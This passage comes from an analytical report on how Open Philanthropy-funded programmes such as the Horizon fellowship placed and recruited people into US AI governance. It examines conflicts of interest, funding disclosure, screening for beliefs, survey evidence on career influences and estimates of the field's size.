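Politico asked the offices what their fellows had achieved, since having a fellow on the staff does not show this. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides and that the senator decided policy. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", so only two of Schumer's three allies clearly had a fellow working on AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but insisted that he put consumers ahead of industry. Rounds's office did not reply. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its AI fellow full-time, and an aide said the fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories and research.

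Offices have good reason to play down the influence of staff they do not pay. The programme publicly listed drafting legislation among the things a congressional fellow might do, and congressional staff do it every day. Politico did not, however, identify any clause that a fellow wrote or any vote that a fellow changed.

The story got simpler as others repeated it. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" but did not mention Horizon. She also noted that five large technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The first cohort of fellows cost about a twenty-fourth of that, though lobbying does not place staff in senators' offices.

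### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, thought that congressional fellows should avoid any issue on which their funders have specific policy interests, and in particular should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where those funders might gain. He told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

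His argument depends on Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies, since it is not one itself. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, its main donor, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer responsible for the fellowship when it opened, was on Anthropic's board by the time of the report. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

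Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said he would put any returns from his investment back into philanthropy. If those statements are true, nobody at the funder stood to profit from a fellow's work, although the companies might still have gained.

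Whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained depended on licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought only a few firms could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench those two. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expected any limit on who may do risky work to favour the companies already leading the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

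A funder can also have a conflict of interest without making any money. People who believe that AI could end humanity care a great deal about what AI law says, and Stretton's rule would cover them too. But it would also stop the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation from paying fellows who work on health. Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed to TechCongress and the AAAS as similar programmes. Restricting only Horizon would require a reason to treat it differently, and the best one is probably its first funder's links to companies that Congress was thinking of regulating.

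Zwetsloot defended Horizon by saying that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team were still its consultants. The matching process partly supports their accounts, because a senator's office can reject any candidate and a fellow can turn down any office. But the hosts have no part in the earlier choice of who enters the pool.

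### Grants to the host institutions

The funder sometimes supported both the fellow and the think tank that hosted them. CSET hosted a member of the first cohort and got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown University $239,061 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy. RAND, another host, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's founding director, had discretion over how to spend both grants.

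A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and that some of its researchers focused on AI's present harms. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing RAND's conclusions.

Politico's most specific example of pressure on Congress came from RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep the document and its authorship off the public internet. Hiday explained that the proposal was not yet final. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, so the episode is better evidence about the funder's grants to think tanks than about its fellowships.

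### Who pays for Horizon

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was most concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, using a supposedly separate foundation to fund foreign-policy experts in congressional offices.

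Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, where Politico got much of its information. It was less open about its funding. Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its funding still came from there. A month later he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy's launch grants had given Horizon some time, and that it now had to raise money widely. Its other supporters by then included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. He also said that Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

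Later figures come from tax filings and are hard to reconcile. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. But Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of Horizon's filing for that year, lists total revenue of $4,351,283. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant when the donor promises it, so Horizon may have counted this one in an earlier year. The 2023 filing also lists $11.9 million in assets and $4.2 million in spending for the year.

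The funders named in the filings changed in 2024. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable. Giving What We Can, the movement's pledging community, gave $104,741 through its American arm. The first two manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends a gift but the tax form names the managing charity, so their nearly $11 million could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people with no link to the movement, or from both. Donor-advised funds are legal and common, but Skaggs's complaint has more force now than in 2023, when the main donor was at least publicly known.

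### Present harms

More broadly, Raji objected to the network's concern with speculative dangers, which she told Politico was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried that lawmakers would neglect problems that existing AI systems were already causing, such as bias, misinformation, and weakened copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction".

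He also argued that Congress might not be able to take on both sets of problems, because its attention to technology is short and people in Washington sense that they will get one chance at AI legislation before it moves on. If he is right, the time a committee spends on extinction leaves less for problems such as discrimination in lending. Hiday replied that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. That is true of analysts, but senators have less time. Levine said that Open Philanthropy funded many groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

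The best test would be a list of what the fellows worked on in each office, but neither side produced one. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. A fellow from the first cohort had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot chose these examples himself, but auditing AI tools for equity is close to what Raji wanted more of.

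Raji thought her side was losing mainly because it was less organised. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. She said the people Open Philanthropy funded were far better coordinated because they were "so homogenous in their ideology". Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Congress and the agencies had so few staff who understood the technology. Zwetsloot hoped the government would one day employ enough of its own experts to make fellowships like his unnecessary.

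### Did the programme screen for beliefs?

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico contrasted these denials with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-run effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023, the wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

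*Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the announcement of the first round, had been blunter. Staff wrote that, besides the right seniority, they would largely look for three things. The first was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and the others were aptitude for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Staff explained in detail how they would judge the last two, but not how they would judge alignment. The application form allowed up to 200 words on how the candidate's interests and plans fitted the funder's goals for technology. For the second round, in 2022, staff dropped the word "longtermist" and asked instead for alignment with the funder's priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

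The first two cohorts therefore faced some kind of test of their outlook, though it may have been mild. A doctor who wanted to prevent pandemics could have passed without any opinion about superintelligence, and the programme did take people like that. A candidate who agreed with Raji that talk of catastrophe distracts from biased algorithms would have found it harder, unless they kept their 200-word answer vague. How strictly staff marked the answers is not public, so we can't tell from the wording alone how much the test narrowed the field.

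According to Levine, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening. Zwetsloot's team chose the fellows, but under criteria that carried Open Philanthropy's name, so the funder may still have influenced selection. When someone asked in 2021 whether the programme would run again, staff said they were short of people who knew both the Washington policy world and Open Philanthropy's priorities.

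The denials fit Horizon's later calls for applicants better. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* asked for people "passionate about making a difference" who had shown some expertise in a technology, and the call for 2027 is similar. Neither mentions longtermism, catastrophic risk or a donor. But according to Opportunity Desk, the 2026 training covered debates on AI and biosecurity policy, as well as memo writing and how the federal government works. The fellowship still appears on the movement's opportunities board and on LessWrong, where readers are more likely than most to have thought about AI catastrophe. It also appears on university careers pages such as Binghamton's.

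### Export controls and the Republican offices

By 2025 critics on the right had taken an interest in Horizon. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Its report focused on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, a policy many people in effective altruism support.

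The strongest evidence came from Horizon's own profiles of two fellows. One, on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had done work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, had studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. Both had worked on export controls, a policy that many in the movement favour, in offices that already dealt with them.

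The Examiner's other example is weaker. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. It would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most powerful chips, and legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. While he was hosting the fellow, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. But national-security hawks have their own reasons to support export controls, and a Republican senator would probably have been wary of China without a fellow's advice.

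Horizon told the Examiner that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts decide what fellows do. An unnamed person close to the institute said the fellows' opinions on export controls and effective altruism varied widely. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also hosted fellows.

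Horizon has kept recruiting for the executive branch under the Trump administration. In 2026 it opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, with a July deadline, to place experienced policy professionals in executive offices as soon as possible. The main fellowship takes about a year from application to placement, which is slow for anyone who expects important decisions soon.

### Where the fellows went afterwards

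The Horizon Institute for Public Service's cohorts have more than doubled in size since the first one. Its job notice *Senior Program Associate* reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 people in training or placement during 2026. The institute says a lack of staff is holding back further growth. In its call for the 2027 cohort, it claims a matching rate of nearly 100%.

Most alumni seem to stay in policy, though the share depends on when and how it is measured. When Horizon had made a little over 50 placements, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, found that every fellow who had finished was still in a policy or public service role. Its staff thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. According to the 2027 call, more than 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government work, but the call doesn't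 give the number of alumni or how long they stayed. Jobs at think tanks count as well as jobs in federal departments.

Some of these people would have gone into policy anyway. The People Lab at Harvard has tried to measure this for other programmes. Its *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) compared fellows with finalists who had applied to the same programmes and missed out. The sample was more than 2,000 applicants to four American fellowships, according to the lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* The researchers used public professional profiles to track applicants' careers before and after they applied, and measured how much more the fellows' employment changed than the finalists' did. This removes any fixed difference that already existed between the groups.

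In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job, which is a large effect, and some of the gap remained eight years after they started. If Horizon's fellowship had the same effect, about 30 of every 100 alumni would be in government because of it, and most of the rest of Horizon's 90% would have found policy work without it. The comparison is loose because the People Lab counted only government jobs. Horizon could make a better one by tracking its own rejected finalists.

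The institute now also helps people who have not won a fellowship. Its Career Accelerator, launched in April 2025, is a part-time remote programme for people at any stage who want to work on AI policy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job notice from early 2026, reports 45 participants in the second cohort and 15 approved career grants, which can be as large as $100,000 each. Horizon hoped to reach 100 to 150 participants a year. The next round runs for nine months from September 2026. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), each participant gets a mentor from a pool that includes Horizon's current and former fellows.

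## How many people came through these routes

The programmes in this history counted the people they had helped, but those counts can't show what share of the field their alumni make up. Measuring that share requires asking people who work in AI governance how they got there. Open Philanthropy came closest in late 2020, when it asked people in or near longtermist work what had brought them to it. It ran a similar survey in 2023. Both covered technical AI safety and other work as well as AI governance.

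### The people Open Philanthropy asked

Open Philanthropy ran a survey in 2020 to learn which community-building projects had helped people, so that it could make better grants, Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Rose worked on those grants and ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led that grantmaking. The survey was invitation-only. Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building to recommend people who were doing or considering longtermist work and had come to look especially promising since mid-2017. Invitees also had to know effective altruism well enough not to find a long questionnaire from Open Philanthropy strange.

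Open Philanthropy gave its advisers a test of how promising a person had to be. An adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to lose a one-off donation of $150,000 to the adviser's second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being magically barred from the field. Rose expected advisers to interpret the test differently and to miss many good people. Some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about, so they helped choose the people who would assess their employers.

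Rose and Zabel invited 242 people to fill out a form that took around three hours, and offered each of them $200 or a donation of that size. Of those invited, 217 (about 90%) answered. Because so few people declined, their absence can hardly have changed the results, but inviting a different group might have.

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do. It separated "AI policy", which included some work on companies' own policies, from technical AI work, general policy, research and community-building. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest in at least two areas, so Rose assigned each of them to one. Rose classed a large group as undecided, partly because they were young. The scores for what had helped people combine all these groups, so they can't show what worked for AI governance in particular. A conference that influenced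 thirty technical researchers and one policy researcher would score the same as one that influenced thirty-one policy researchers.

### How the survey scored influences

The questionnaire began with a question about what had most increased each respondent's expected good effect on the world, compared with people of similar ability and background. Respondents could name anything since the start of their teens, including their families and temperaments. They then picked the four most important factors, making 867 choices in total. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups in or near the movement only after making these choices.

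They rated each of the 34, and Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points. An item got 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same numbers if it had hindered the person. Respondents could use "helped a lot" only three times. Rose then worked out each item's share of the credit:

share = sum of (weight × points for that item) ÷ sum of (weight × points for all items)

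Each respondent's weight was a guess at how much good their career would do. A small group of advisers made the guesses, and Rose and Zabel averaged them. One person with a weight of 100 was meant to represent as much good as two people with a weight of 50. If a person with a weight of 100 ticked "helped" for a book, the book gained 300 points, as many as it would have gained from thirty people with a weight of 10 who ticked "slightly helped". In the unweighted version, everyone's weight was 1. Open Philanthropy kept the individual weights private and stressed how uncertain they were. The weights tended to be higher for people who had been in the field longer, because those people had had more time to impress the advisers.

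Rose also measured how often respondents put an item among the three on the list that had helped them most, how often they had put it among their four top factors before seeing the list, and what share had mentioned it anywhere in those early answers.

The measures sometimes disagreed. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy would read their answers and could see who had written them. Local and student groups ranked first or tied for first without the list, and fourth or seventh with it. Rose checked 50 responses closely and found that about a fifth of these people contradicted themselves by leaving one of their top factors out of their final three while including an item that had not been a top factor. Rose recommended weighting the four measures about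 equally and treating the results with some suspicion.

### What respondents credited

Depending on the measure, organisations got 60–70% of the credit among the 34 items, books and other written works got 20–30%, and groups and discussion platforms got 10–20%. The items that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Most of CEA's points came from its conferences. No item got more than 10% of the total points, and the highest-scoring items got about 40 times as many as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few projects had done over 100 times as much as the rest.

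Only one measure could include direct contact with particular people, such as advice or introductions. On that measure, direct contact got about 30% of the credit, organisations 40%, written works 15% and groups 10%. Some of the credit for a conference or fellowship may therefore belong to people the newcomer met there. All these shares leave out influences from outside the movement. Slightly more than half of the factors that respondents listed before seeing the 34 items had no clear link to the movement, such as having a supportive family.

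Of the 217 respondents, 155 had some contact with an effective altruism group, and respondents mentioned 66 such groups. Rose calculated each group's share of the points that went to groups.

| Groups | Share of all groups' points, unweighted | Share of all groups' points, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| The ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
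| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were older than many others, so they had more time to influence people. The weighted shares are higher because the advisers thought more highly of the careers of people these groups had helped.

In rounder figures, Rose put the four universities' share of the groups' credit at 40–55%. Groups and platforms got 10–20% of the credit for all 34 items, which would give the four universities about 4% (40% of 10%) to 11% (55% of 20%) of the total. Their true share must be lower, because the 10–20% also covers online forums and meetups for readers of LessWrong, which Rose left out when comparing groups. The points allow a tighter limit. Local and student groups were one of the 34 items, and no item got more than 10% of the points, so the groups at these four universities can't have got much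 more than 5%. That is still a lot for a handful of student societies. But a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the group they credited, so some of them were probably keen before it did anything for them.

### Where they studied and how they heard

Of Open Philanthropy's respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, according to a list that Rose made by averaging two rankings. For undergraduate study alone the figure was 44%, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement. The advisers may have favoured people with such degrees, known more of them, or noticed that they were doing well, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

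MIT's share of respondents is hard to explain if student groups did most of the recruiting. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge, but MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two had about 12,000 each. An MIT undergraduate was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yet Rose named MIT as a place where a group might have done much more. An unusually high share of respondents (68%) had studied science, engineering or computing, so many MIT students may have become interested in AI without a group's help.

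Half of the respondents who gave an age had first heard of effective altruism's ideas, or closely related ones, by age 20, and the mean age was about 21. Open Philanthropy found that 27% had heard of them by 18. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. The median year of first contact was 2015, so the typical respondent had known the ideas for about five years by the time of the survey. Another person, such as a friend or relative, played a part in 36% of the introductions, but no one was named more than twice.

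In 2020, the EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose compared how people in the two surveys had first heard of effective altruism and found broadly similar results, with personal contact the most common route in both. About 7% of EA Survey respondents had first heard of it through a podcast, compared with 2% of Open Philanthropy's. The share was lower in Open Philanthropy's survey because most of its respondents had joined before 2020, when many podcast listeners arrived.

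The two groups differed more in what had helped them. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, respondents could choose up to three things that had most improved their ability to do good. They chose personal contacts most often (38.7%), followed by the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%), GiveWell (32.1%) and effective altruism groups (25.6%). Open Philanthropy's list of the most robust influences included FHI and Bostrom but not GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the EA Survey, more engaged members were more likely to credit groups, conferences and 80,000 Hours' advice calls, while less engaged members were more likely to credit GiveWell. Groups may have made people more engaged, or engaged people may have been more likely to go to groups.

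### The people the survey missed

Open Philanthropy considered everyone who answered its 2020 survey a success. If 200 students went to a group's meetings and two became researchers who credited it, Open Philanthropy would hear only from those two. Rose acknowledged that the survey captured very little about people who started towards longtermist work and then turned away, and even less about people the movement had put off altogether.

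It also had no comparison group. Finding out whether the two researchers needed the student group would require following similar students at a university that didn't have one. Respondents could only guess what they would have done otherwise, and they were often judging events from several years earlier. Someone who has made many friends in a group may also find it hard to imagine having the same career without it.

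Rose thought that most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018. The Cambridge AI governance course and Open Philanthropy's policy fellowship did not start until 2021, the year GovAI left Oxford. The survey is therefore evidence about career advice, student groups and the early FHI, but hardly any evidence about the later fellowships.

### The 2023 survey and the case for spending

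In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, about their careers. Asya Bergal (2026) used the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* to argue for more recruitment. Her team at Coefficient Giving funds capacity-building, the organisation's term for attracting and training people and connecting them with one another. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include 80,000 Hours, CEA, BlueDot Impact, MATS and university groups.

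Bergal mainly argues that recruitment multiplies a person's effect. If someone spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do useful work for the rest of their life, the friend's career is worth far more than the work the first person could have done in that time. She says this depends on how good that work would have been and on how easy it is to change the friend's career. She offers the surveys as evidence that changing someone's career is fairly easy.

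As in 2020, respondents named their top four influences without a list to choose from. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
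| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Cambridge's online AI safety course | 5 | 2% |

Neither GovAI nor Horizon appears among the 27 entries that Bergal lists, so the 60% mainly reflects student groups, 80,000 Hours and conferences. The absence of the two fellowships is weak evidence of how well either worked, because Horizon was only a year old and most respondents probably did other kinds of work. Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves, and that people may have thought of funded programmes because the funder was asking. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

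She also asked some people for their stories, and acknowledged choosing them selectively. Catherine Brewer's comes closest, among these sources, to covering the whole pipeline. Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, then joined Oxford's effective altruism group and made friends there who cared about AI safety. A friend suggested she apply to the Cambridge fellowship that became ERA. After that she did GovAI's fellowship, and she now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. Brewer guessed that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had perhaps sped this up by six months. Julian Hazell, who also works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says a career grant and the GovAI fellowship got him started much faster, but that he "probably would've eventually found [his] way into AI governance work regardless".

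These two accounts weaken the multiplier argument, which depends on the recruiter gaining a whole career. If the recruit would have arrived anyway six months later, the recruiter has gained only six months of work, and could have done as much by doing the work themselves for six months. The same career could also be counted several times, since 80,000 Hours, the Oxford group, the Cambridge fellowship and GovAI could each include all of Brewer's future work in their results. The programmes may have done more for people who would never otherwise have looked for such a job, but nobody has measured how common they are.

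One reader asked whether Bergal had accounted for what recruits gave up, and could not see why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should work on AI safety. Another expected that perhaps half of newcomers to technical research would never catch up with AI systems in ability, so recruiting them would be pointless, but thought this applied much less to policy work. Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to the public or giving power to people who make things worse. She believes it has probably done much more good than harm, even after accounting for Sam Bankman-Fried.

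Bergal thinks effective altruism was a more common route before 2023 for people now doing important work on AI safety, and that newcomers now often encounter AI safety first. If she is right, a figure from either survey would probably overstate effective altruism's share of recent arrivals. It would probably not overstate Coefficient Giving's share, because Coefficient Giving funds both effective altruism and AI safety programmes.

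### How large the field is

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of the growth to active recruitment and training. 80,000 Hours has an interest in that explanation, and public attention to AI also grew greatly over the same period.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 300 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2022, and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 the technical group had doubled to about 600 and the other had grown fivefold to about 500. The figure of 500 comes from a list of 45 organisations with 489 staff, including 50 at the European AI Office, 40 at GovAI and 20 at CSET. The compiler used search engines and an AI research tool to find the organisations, then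 visited their websites and guessed how many staff worked on AI safety.

The list both overcounts and undercounts. A reader at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed at the centre worked on governing very advanced AI, and pointed out that the list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic. RAND is also missing, as are congressional offices, where many of Horizon's fellows work. The list leaves out anyone who does this work at a place not thought of as an AI safety organisation.

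The bigger difficulty is deciding who belongs to the field. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says that relatively few people who work on AI governance share its focus on transformative AI. Most of the others, who include specialists in privacy, liability and discrimination, would have come through law schools, government and ordinary academic careers. Over 300 researchers now use "AI governance" as a label on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022, but the label doesn't show whether they focus on transformative AI.

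A narrower definition causes the opposite problem. In late 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it had reason to think knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The 229 are more than twice the 100 or so full-time workers in the other estimate for that year, partly because people can know about the subject without having a job in it. If researchers inside the movement draw up such a list from those they know of, most people on it will have some connection with the movement, however they entered the field.

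### The missing figure

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI governance workers who came through these routes. The closest is the 60% from 2023, but it covers a selected group, combines governance with other work, and counts only the influences people put in their top four.

Counting the programmes' alumni doesn't give a reliable share either. Clay's data include 118 GovAI alumni and 62 from Talos Network, and Horizon reports more than 80 placements. Together they come to about 260, or just over half of the 489 staff in the 2025 count. But some of these people have left the field, some were already established in it, and others work in offices that the count leaves out. Some may also have done more than one of the programmes. The fellowships have had enough participants to have supplied a large part of the narrower field, but the ratio can't show that they did.

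A better count would start with a list of everyone who worked on AI governance on a given date in think tanks, universities, companies, legislatures and government departments, whether or not they had any link to the movement. People whose work concerned very advanced systems would be marked separately. A random sample of 200 from the list would give the percentage who came through these routes to within about seven points either way, if nearly everyone replied. Researchers could find most fellowships in public career profiles, as Clay did, but would have to ask people about reading courses, student groups and advice calls. They would count only what came before a person's first job in the field, so that a fellowship taken by an experienced official was not counted as recruitment.

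That would give the share of workers who used each route, which could be larger than the share who needed it. To tell the two apart, GovAI, Horizon and 80,000 Hours would have to compare the people they accepted with applicants they narrowly rejected, as the People Lab did for other fellowships.

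## How recruitment could select for shared beliefs

The main criticism of these programmes is that effective altruism's recruiters filled AI governance with people who shared the movement's priors. Critics claim both that recruits' beliefs are more alike than those of equally able people who never applied, and that the routes into the field made them alike. Even an exact count of the people who came through the programmes would not show whether the critics are right. Recruits could agree because the evidence is good, rather than because of how they were recruited.

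A field can fill up with like-minded people even if no one rejects applicants for disagreeing. Beliefs affect who hears about the field and who finds it interesting. They may also affect whom selectors prefer, which recruits change their minds and who leaves. A common funder then helps decide whose projects go ahead.

### Selection and persuasion in numbers

An invented example shows how modest preferences at several steps can add up. Suppose 3,200 students hear about AI governance, and 640 of them (20%) already believe that advanced AI may be catastrophic. Getting a job takes four steps: applying for a reading course, finishing it, winning a research fellowship and getting hired. At each step, a believer has a 50% chance of going on and a doubter has a 25% chance. The last column shows what would happen if belief had no effect on a student's chances, but a third of the remaining doubters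 were persuaded at each step.

| Stage | Believers left | Doubters left | Believers' share, selection only | Believers' share, persuasion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 640 | 2,560 | 20% | 20% |
| Applied for the course | 320 | 640 | 33% | 47% |
| Finished the course | 160 | 160 | 50% | 64% |
| Won a fellowship | 80 | 40 | 67% | 76% |
| Got a job | 40 | 10 | 80% | 84% |

With selection only, 40 of the 50 people who get jobs are believers. The odds start at 1 believer to 4 non-believers and double at each of the four steps, reaching 16 to 4, or 80% believers.

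People running a single step of recruitment would not notice that it selected for shared beliefs unless they asked applicants what they believed. For example, the staff who choose research fellows could start with an applicant pool that is half believers, pick a group that is two-thirds believers, and honestly say that they had picked the best proposals.

The result depends heavily on the invented ratio. If believers were one and a half times as likely as doubters to pass each step, 56% of those who got jobs would be believers. If they were 1.2 times as likely, 34% would be.

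With persuasion only, the share of doubters falls from 80% to 53%, 36%, 24% and finally 16%, so 84% end up as believers. A survey of 50 new employees would not show whether selection or persuasion had occurred, because it would find about 40 believers with selection and 42 with persuasion, and chance often produces a gap that small. Their beliefs when they first heard of the field would show which had occurred, because 40 of the 50 were already believers in the selection case and only about 10 were in the persuasion case.

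Programmes would have to ask people about their beliefs early. If someone changed her mind in a student group and applied to GovAI a year later, GovAI's records would show that she already held the belief when she entered, and only the group's records would show the change. Programmes would also have to follow people who dropped out, and convince applicants that their answers would not affect their chances. Even evidence that a programme changed people's minds would not show that it did so with good arguments, because people also change their minds when all their new friends agree.

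### Hearing about the field and finding it interesting

The best-known study of how the beliefs spread is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, who worked together at Princeton. It appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to a talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they claim that the group sustains itself through community-building and research that reinforce each other.

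Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where this happens: career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* that they began in 2022 by looking at the people and projects the FTX Future Fund supported. Those people had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. Many had started with blogs and then read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books on effective altruism. They also posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts.

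The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university society, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in AI because of them. Catherine Brewer described a similar path to Coefficient Giving. But Ahmed and her co-authors wanted to describe a culture, so they did not measure what people believed before they joined. They also chose not to study rival communities in depth. Their paper is good evidence that these channels exist, but it can't show how strong they are or whether other young fields are more open. It also covers AI safety as a whole, and AI governance has drawn more people from law and politics than the list of disciplines suggests.

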